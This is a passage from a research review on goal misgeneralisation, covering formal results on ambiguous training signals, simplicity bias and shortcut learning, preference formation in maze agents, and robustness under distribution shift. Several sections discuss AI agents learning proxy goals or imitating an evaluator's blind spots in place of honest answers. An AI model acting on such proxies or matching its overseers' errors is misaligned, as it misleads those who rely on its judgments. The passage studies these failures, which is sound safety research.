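This is a failure of the training signal, not goal misgeneralisation, because the agent does exactly what training rewards. The theorem also requires, among other technical conditions, that the agent's decision affect nothing except its own reward. A program that only labels code meets this condition, but one that edits the code it is judging may not.

In the second result, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on another distribution. Training is then ambiguous between telling the truth and matching the evaluator, so Lemma 1 applies. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator. Correcting every label therefore removes the certainty of failure but does not guarantee honesty.

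### How much does past behaviour rule out?

Observed behaviour can still narrow down what an agent will do. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected utility according to a causal model of the world. They initially assume that an observer knows the agent's utility and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are accurate in the training environment.

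In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. A blood-pressure variable equals 1 for 40% of patients in training, and a new drug will set it to 1 for everyone. Among those 40%, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, which contributes 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage across the whole population. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Their contribution could be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI could therefore estimate treatment 1's total advantage as anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

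An observer could rule out more if the agent had more experience of the new condition. With the same success rates, if the variable had equalled 1 for more than two thirds of the training patients, the known part would outweigh the unknown part, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed but not how it has changed. In the blood-pressure example, the observer already knows the goal, so all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the agent's beliefs.

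In the next version of the example, the agent has a proxy for health instead of the intended measure. For each treatment and blood-pressure value, an outcome that is good on the intended measure is also good on the proxy with a probability of at least α. With α = 0.9, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and that of treatment 0 falls from −0.8 to −0.82. With α = 0, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, so the observer learns nothing.

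Friedl and colleagues say this result covers only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility under shifts. Bellot and colleagues make the broader claim that an observer needs to know the correlation only in familiar settings, because the bounds already allow for uncertainty about new ones. Their calculation supports this claim when the intervention does not change how the agent judges outcomes.

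Even so, the result offers little help with the worst cases of goal misgeneralisation. The lower limit is α times the probability, in training, that the new condition occurs together with a good outcome, minus 1. If a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the goal never occurred in training, that probability is zero and the limit is −1, however closely the two agreed elsewhere.

### Possible is not the same as likely

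Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either "for all the developers know". A process that always produced the honest agent would still count as indifferent if the developers had no grounds for knowing this, so Lemma 1 doesn't give the probability of a wrong goal. Evidence about inductive bias, meaning which agents training tends to produce, could therefore remove the indifference without any change to the training. The theorems leave out inductive bias.

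*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys over chests, but considers this much less likely for a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When asked about collecting keys without opening chests, the language model GPT-4o rejected the idea as inefficient given the object of the game. This shows that the model can identify the intended goal, but not that the goal would guide its actions after further training. Broad training data also helps a model pursue either the intended goal or an unintended one. A model that has read a great deal about programming will know more about correct code, but also more about the mistakes engineers make, which it needs to know to imitate their labels.

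Developers could also break the exact ambiguity by training on situations where the goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that developers can do this once they have identified such situations, and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. In the code example, an engineer could plant subtle bugs and so know the right label without finding them. Training on these bugs would rule out the goal of predicting what the engineer would notice unaided, but not a goal such as detecting the kinds of bug that engineers plant, which could still fail on bugs nobody has thought of.

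A real training process could also drop the assumption that feedback depends only on behaviour. Under that assumption, two agents that give identical answers throughout training receive identical feedback, however they produce those answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Researchers can sometimes find a relevant internal signal, as they did with the cheese channels in the maze network. But someone has to check that the signal tracks the truth and not the engineer's opinion. If the check uses only code that the engineer judges correctly, it can't show which of the two the signal tracks.

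The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Real systems may not meet this assumption, but dropping it does not reliably make the problem easier. An agent with no representation of the engineer's blind spots could not deliberately reproduce them, which would remove one rival goal. But the agent could also lack any variable that matches what the developers mean by "correct", and then it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

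Finally, Lemma 1 assumes that agents are exactly optimal in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that real training almost never achieves this, because networks, data and computing power are limited. The lemma therefore describes an idealised case, but imperfect training can make the ambiguity worse. If training tolerates small losses, a rival goal no longer has to match the intended one everywhere in S. It can give worse results in a few rare situations and still persist, because correcting it would barely raise the average reward.

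## Which of the goals that fit the data do networks learn?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Most of the evidence about this bias comes from image classifiers, which have no goals. But even a very small model shows how training can favour an intended feature over a proxy, or the reverse, regardless of what the designers wanted.

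### A model with two features

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct answer is always x₁, so x₁ is the intended feature. In the training data, x₂ = k·x₁ for some fixed number k, which makes x₂ a proxy. Any weights with w₁ + k·w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, (0, 1/k) use only the proxy, and infinitely many other pairs use both.

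Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. With squared loss, each nudge is proportional to the prediction error times the weight's own input. Since x₂ is always k times x₁, w₂ always moves k times as far as w₁. Training therefore stops at

w₁ = 1/(1 + k²), w₂ = k/(1 + k²).

These are the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares.

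With k = 1, the weights are (0.5, 0.5). If a shift reverses the sign of x₂, the correct output for an input with x₁ = 1 is still 1, but the model predicts 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With k = 2, the weights are (0.2, 0.4) and the prediction is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With k = 0.5, the weights are (0.8, 0.4) and the prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is much closer to the correct output.

The model relies on the more prominent feature, whatever the designers intended. Recording x₂ in units half the size would change k from 1 to 2. This would add no information and leave every training prediction the same, but it would change what the model does after the shift.

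The result also depends on the starting weights. A model that starts at (1, 0) makes no errors in training, so its weights never move, and the reversal causes it no errors. With k = 1, a model that starts at (0, 1) also never moves, but the reversal changes its prediction from 1 to −1. In general, gradient descent in this model ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the data, so an earlier stage of training can affect the result.

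### Shortcuts

Large networks build their own features, so it is harder to predict which will be prominent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates shortcuts with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer distinguished stars from moons.

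Location is not an obviously simple rule here, because the network has to combine vertical and horizontal position, but it was easy for this network, in which every unit connects to every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Which rule is easiest to learn therefore depends on the architecture as well as the training data, the loss function and the optimisation algorithm.

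A network that relies on a shortcut can still generalise widely, as when image classifiers confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", which resembles goal misgeneralisation in an agent. They also adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. The same caution applies to crediting an agent with a goal.

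### When a simple feature crowds out the rest

Networks often learn simple functions rather than complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. The simple feature needed one piece, while the complex features, which arranged the classes in five alternating bands, needed four. Each feature was enough to predict every label.

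They then shuffled some features across examples, so that those features carried no information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. This was also true with 249 complex features and only one simple one.

The pattern also appeared in images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where the digit was always 0 for cars and 1 for trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of these designs could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on photographs alone.

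In these tests the simple feature predicted the label as well as the complex ones did. In another experiment, the complex features predicted every label, while the simple feature predicted only 95% of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of the test examples wrong, even after an extensive search over training settings. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the examples where the simple feature failed, but in some way that didn't help on new examples. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100% accuracy. Adding training situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may therefore not be enough to make a network learn the intended goal.

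Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that these results hold beyond the datasets they built. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that such studies use partly artificial data because researchers have no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Natural images rarely contain one perfectly clean, simple cue next to a much harder one.

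### Why learning one feature slows down another

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes a mechanism that could produce this imbalance. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. In a two-way task, an example's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer. The example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to less than 0.007 at m = 5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 5, the example contributes only about 1/75 as much to learning its other features as it did at m = 0.

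The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features can slow down the learning of rarer ones in this way. Pezeshki and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified wide network whose output is roughly linear in its weights. When the learning of two features is coupled, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

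They also ran a test with coloured digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so digit shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one set of training images and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images. Inductive bias is not the whole explanation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so using it reduced average training error.

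A modified loss that penalises large outputs raised the test score to 68.4%, although Pezeshki and colleagues chose its settings using the test environment. The network trained with this loss still relied on colour when images contained no digit, scoring 9.4% on them, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned to use shape, the intended feature. The training images therefore contained enough information to learn shape, but ordinary training had made little use of it.

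Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks the best move in every game with a red arrow. A network can reach zero training loss by learning to play chess or by learning to read the arrows. In their view, learning to read the arrows is harmless in itself, but training then stops pushing the network to learn chess. Calling it harmless seems too generous for an agent, because even if the agent had learned both skills, its behaviour in a game with misleading arrows would depend on which one it used.

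### Features that a network holds but does not rely on

Networks sometimes learn more than their answers suggest. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with a water or land background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each network handled worst. This accuracy was 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, and 38.4% when it matched in all of them.

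The researchers then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and retested the same networks. Accuracy rose to about 94% in both cases, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The networks could recognise the birds well, even though the background had often determined their predictions.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. When the simple digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. But a simple classifier using the networks' internal features could still identify what the harder half of the image showed when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the harder half was a photograph of a car or truck, the classifier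 could not do this reliably if the digit always matched the label, but it could if the digit matched 99% of the time.

This suggests that developers can correct the problem without retraining the whole network. They replace only the last layer, which weighs the features and produces the answer, and train the new layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a task of recognising blond hair, where blond men made up about 1% of the training images, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

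Retraining the last layer requires someone to first identify the spurious feature and collect balanced data. It also corrects some biases only partly. On images whose shape and texture conflict, one ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the entire network on those images gave 81.4%.

An agent could similarly detect what its designers want but give it too little weight. For example, the maze network registered cheese outside the corner but often went to the corner anyway. In such cases, a little retraining might correct the behaviour without teaching the agent a new concept.

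### Transformers, and whether the bias is harmful

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also favour simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies k-parity tasks, which are hard because the network has to combine k particular bits to determine whether an odd number of them equal 1. The paper describes other 2026 research on simple logical functions, including parity, in which the bias towards simplicity was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn.

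According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model can predict text from many easy cues, such as a memorised phrase, a sentence pattern, a style or a topic. The paper's theory supports the view that transformers have a simplicity bias. To counter it, the paper proposes briefly training a small model to find the examples that contain easy cues, then adding copies or rephrasings of the harder examples to the main model's training data.

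*Position* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single words and of adjacent word pairs early in training. It also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns just happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect. If frequency matters more than simplicity, a network could learn a common proxy even when it is more complicated than the intended goal. However, the pattern a model learns first may not be the one that guides its behaviour at the end of training.

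Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias is a problem. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the bias works very well on average but not for every task, and that the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function that each unit applies to its input. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes its role in different types of image task. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) goes further and calls the bias more of a "design goal". It reports that larger models seem to have an additional simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data.

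These views are compatible with the evidence of harm. If the prominent feature remains reliable, ignoring weaker ones protects a network from overfitting, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows both effects in one experiment, using handwritten digits with an added pixel as a spurious feature. It compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method that updates the weights from small batches of data, with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. As in the two-feature model, the result depended on prominence. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

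More data may change which rule a network learns, but only if the more complex rule predicts the training data better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the length of the rule and the length of the information it leaves unexplained. If an intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example by predicting better, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. If the shortcut already predicts the training data perfectly, the intended rule saves nothing, and no amount of similar data will favour it.

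On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts. It is harder for the theory to explain why the networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues kept to a 95% accurate feature when perfect ones were available. Those networks may have needed more data, or gradient descent may have failed to find the shorter description.

### How training history shapes an agent's preferences

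Brown and Young looked for these biases in agents that pursue objects in mazes. Each agent trained in 8-by-8 mazes where one kind of object, such as a red cross, gave the reward. The reward never indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Twelve agents trained on a single kind of object, and copies of them then trained on a second kind, which gave another 96 agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. To fit their predictive model, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, for a total of 298.

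The test used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never served as a goal. Each agent spent 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. The 89.73% accuracy mentioned earlier is for predicting held-out choices from one score per object. It excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

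Shape mattered more than colour overall, but not for every object. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the least influential feature, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first. One that learned to reach blue diamonds and then crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the agent with a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. This resembles blocking in animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe how an animal that already associates a light with food sometimes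 fails to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. Their model gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. It simulates training by raising the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a target, dividing the increase between features according to how salient they are. If every feature is equally salient and starts at zero, and the target is 1, simple arithmetic gives the following values:

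| Training sequence | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on red diamonds, red is already worth 0.5, so a red cross needs only another 0.5 to reach the target, and red and cross gain 0.25 each. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the goals share no feature, each of their four features ends up at 0.5 whichever goal is trained first, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in such cases. As in the two-feature model, each stage of training makes the smallest change that satisfies the current task.

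In the full model, features differ in salience, and training on one can change the value of another. Under its fitted numbers, about two thirds of the value an agent gains from training on a red cross goes to the cross shape and one third to the colour red. For a red diamond, slightly more goes to red than to the diamond shape. This matches the difference between the two agents' preferences.

The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and predicts preferences from training history alone. In 87.71% of cases, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure falls to 79.03%. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures, so earlier training matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model,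 at 87.10% and 78.58%.

Brown and Young measured those accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the model. They also measured the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies of each outcome, where zero is a perfect match. The gap barely grew, from 0.151 to 0.153, when they tested the model on agents left out of the fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the outcomes for agents with two. The gap was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that considered only the last stage and 0.378 for random guessing.

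The setting is still very simple. All the agents used the same convolutional design and training algorithm, with a single random seed each. Their goals had only two attributes, and Brown and Young assume in their model that the values of those attributes add together. They also mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and early goals. Their results alone therefore can't show whether early values persist in language models, which also train in stages but on far more varied tasks.

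## Does better performance mean a more stable objective?

Developers usually choose between models by their performance on held-out data from the training distribution. If higher-scoring models also relied less on proxies, ordinary progress would make learned goals more stable. In large comparisons of image classifiers, those that are more accurate before a shift are usually more accurate after it too, which looks encouraging at first.

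### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses only 5.

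To compare such models fairly, they fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary models. It gives the accuracy to expect after the shift from a model with a given accuracy before it. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that expectation:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift).

ImageNetV2 is a new set of test images that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. A curve relating accuracy on the old test to accuracy on the new one explained almost all the variation in the new scores (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The noisiest of the four comparisons between datasets had an r² of 0.83.

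Most models built with a robustness technique had little or no effective robustness on these natural shifts. Success on artificial shifts, such as blurred images, was only weakly correlated with success on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Models trained on far more data were the main exception, but their gains were small and uneven. The best of them cut the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another model trained on 300 times the usual number of images gained nothing.

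Models with high effective robustness can also be less accurate after a shift. Some models trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. Their accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with, and after the shift it was still 8.5 points lower on average than that of the ordinary models they were derived from.

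A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other datasets in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test data against its accuracy on the shifted data, using a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and tested on a newly collected test set, the linear fit had an R² of 0.997. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on images from later years and scored on the region where they did worst, it was 0.984.

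Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

### Why the line appears, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. The shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor α, spreads each cloud by a factor γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses, so the push barely affects its accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by about α/γ. If that ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 98% accuracy falls to about 92%, and one with 84% falls to about 76%.

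The proof requires the push to be independent of the classifiers. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the push. An agent's own optimisation could also violate this assumption, because the agent's errors influence which states it reaches.

Real datasets also gave exceptions. Among models that detected tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

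The linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift may reflect how mild the tests are. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, describe an earlier explanation that relies on two conditions: each example is about as likely to appear before the shift as after it, and weaker models rarely get an example right that a stronger model gets wrong. A situation that distinguishes a goal from a proxy breaks the first condition because it is rare in training. It may also break the second, because a weaker model that never learned the proxy may handle it better.

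### A better model in training can be a worse one later

A small calculation shows how the relation can reverse. Suppose an intended rule gives the right answer 75% of the time everywhere. A spurious rule is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time after a shift. A model uses the spurious rule on a randomly chosen share p of inputs and the intended rule on the rest. Its accuracy is

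before the shift: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.75 + 0.15p

after the shift: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.75 − 0.65p.

| Share of inputs decided by the spurious rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

For each point of accuracy that a model gains in training by relying on the spurious rule, it loses more than four points in the new setting. A developer who chooses the model with the best training score will therefore get the one that performs worst after the shift.

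These proportions are close to those in the coloured-digit experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, where colour was the spurious feature. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found the same collapse on a similar benchmark, where several standard methods scored well when colour predicted the label in the usual direction and poorly when the relation was reversed.

The same arithmetic can also produce a rising line when all the models rely on the spurious rule equally. Suppose every model uses the spurious rule on half of its inputs and the intended rule on the other half, where its accuracy, q, varies from model to model. Overall accuracy is then 0.5q + 0.45 before the shift and 0.5q + 0.05 after it. Models with a higher q do better in both settings, but every model loses exactly 40 points, so a plot of their results would show a perfectly straight line.

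Models can therefore stay on the line while their reliance on a proxy remains heavy and constant. Effective robustness is more informative in this example. If a model used the spurious rule on only 30% of inputs and had q = 0.75, it would score 79.5% before the shift and 55.5% after it. The line predicts 39.5% after the shift, so the model's effective robustness is 16 points, all due to its lower reliance on the proxy. In real data, effective robustness could have other sources, such as training images that resemble the test images.

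### Noise leaves room for the proxy

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that trained networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution can do worse on shifted data. They used coloured digits and satellite images, with colour or geographic region as the spurious feature, and gave some of the training images wrong labels. They trained more than 400 models on the satellite images. The more accurate models did worse on the shifted test when half the labels were subject to noise and the models trained until they fitted every label. Without the noise, the more accurate models did better on the shifted test, as they usually do.

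The effect seems to depend on memorising the noise. Models that did not fit every noisy label still showed a positive relation, though a weaker one. Sanyal and colleagues explain that the intended features cannot account for a wrong label, so a network that fits one has to use irrelevant features. A shift in those features can then change the network's answers.

A spurious correlation was not enough by itself. The calculation above also includes noise, because the intended rule is right only 75% of the time, which leaves a quarter of the answers for some other rule to explain. If the intended rule were always right, using the spurious one on a share p of inputs would lower accuracy to 1 − 0.1p before the shift and 1 − 0.9p after it, so the best model in training would also be the best one after the shift.

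For agents, the counterpart of label noise is a reward that sometimes contradicts the intended goal, for example because a human rater made a mistake. In those cases, an agent can gain reward only by learning something other than the goal. More careful feedback might therefore make the goal more stable than further training on the existing feedback would.

One simulation used 300 features, only one of which mattered. With 20% of labels wrong, larger datasets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it after the shift, because the classifier used more of the irrelevant features to memorise the additional errors. With clean labels, more data improved accuracy in both cases.

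The reversal also depended on the direction of the shift. It was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights the classifier had wrongly placed on irrelevant features, and it gradually disappeared as the shift became perpendicular to them. This fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which a random shift is nearly perpendicular to those weights and leaves the line intact.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

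Ordinary training often does as well on shifted benchmarks as methods designed to avoid spurious features. This may be because spurious features do little harm in practice, or because most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would make them harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that when these conditions hold, "accuracy on the line", the strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in and out of distribution, disappears. Most leading datasets still show this correlation, which suggests that they don't meet the conditions.

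Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a classifier for collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing at a new hospital counts as a distribution shift, but it can reveal this error only if some X-rays there show a collapsed lung without a tube, or a tube without a collapsed lung.

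Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious relation. But the absence of a line is only a first sign that a benchmark is useful. In the tumour images, for instance, the scatter may come partly from chance differences between models. A line can also remain after a harmful reversal if every model compared relies on the proxy equally, as the calculation with constant reliance shows.

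A benchmark's average accuracy can also hide the reversal. Suppose the spurious rule from the earlier example is still 90% accurate on 90% of the new inputs but is reversed on the other 10%, where its accuracy falls to 10%. A model that always uses the rule scores 82% overall, compared with 75% for a model that never does. The model that uses the rule keeps the higher overall score until reversed cases make up almost 19% of the new inputs.

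In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such hidden groups. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on each dataset, then used an optimiser to select test examples on which the models that were better before the shift did worse after it. On a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation between the models' accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. Within a selected group of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation was about 6% of the test images.

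The optimiser selected images to produce a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising by itself. But the researchers measured the final correlations on models not used in the selection. Random groups of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and groups of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak positive one, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. Some selected images also had something in common, such as those from a wildlife dataset, which tended to show partly hidden bobcats or come from infrared cameras.

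This still doesn't prove that the models relied on a spurious feature. If an image has the wrong label, a better model will more often recognise what it really shows and be marked wrong. The comparison with frequently misclassified images makes label errors a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. The claim in the published abstract is also weaker than in an earlier version, with the positive correlation changed from something that "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of example to something that "can be an artifact" of it.

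Good accuracy on the worst-performing group in training doesn't guarantee good worst-group accuracy after a shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in which the mix of labels from each data source changes. Across five training runs, the size of the shift strongly predicted worst-group accuracy afterwards, but worst-group accuracy before the shift was not a strong predictor, though five runs is a small sample.

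### Scale, or training data that already cover the test?

Many recent systems first train on huge, varied collections of data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions. It was much more robust than earlier classifiers on several shifted versions of ImageNet. Researchers have since debated whether this robustness came from scale or from training data that already contained images like those in the tests.

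Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compared several possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective. They found that a more varied training distribution was the main cause and that the others contributed little or nothing. This is consistent with an earlier result from Taori and colleagues, who cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size and found that accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

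Varied training data could help because the network learns more general features, or because the data includes images similar to those in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed images from a CLIP-style training set until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are. Performance fell somewhat but stayed well above that of a model trained on ImageNet, so training images that closely matched the test images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

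A second 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed whole styles from the training data instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than models trained on both. The two results are compatible because a model doesn't need near-copies of the test images but benefits greatly from having seen other images in the same style.

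More recently, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how much the domains in standard benchmarks differ from one another and found that they cluster closely together. It suggests that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data overlap with them. The models' robustness is still useful, because a system trained on most of what it will later encounter is safer than one that wasn't. But success on familiar data is weak evidence about how a model will handle shifts outside its training range.

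Later training can also reduce the benefit of pretraining. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 images lost less accuracy on the new test set than the usual line predicts. After further training on CIFAR-10, similar models returned to the line. On wildlife photographs, however, pretrained models kept a different relation from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that the varied camera angles in ImageNet may have helped there, and that pretraining has less to add for satellite images because they are all taken from above.

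Training on a wider range of inputs also leaves it unclear whether a model has learned the intended goal or a proxy, unless the feedback on the added inputs distinguishes between them.

### Do capabilities generalise further than goals?

Some researchers expect that as systems become more capable, their skills will carry over to new situations while their goals do not. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that at some point a system's capabilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, and that the training meant to give it good goals will then turn out to have been shallow. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but when humans became able to reason about this, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception.

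Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gives a reason for the asymmetry in *AGI Ruin*. A system with a false belief will make bad predictions that reveal the mistake. The same sound methods of reasoning also work across different domains. But many different goals are compatible with accurate beliefs, and nothing in the world penalises a system for having a goal its designers didn't want. Ngo and colleagues' planning agent with a biased reward model is an example.

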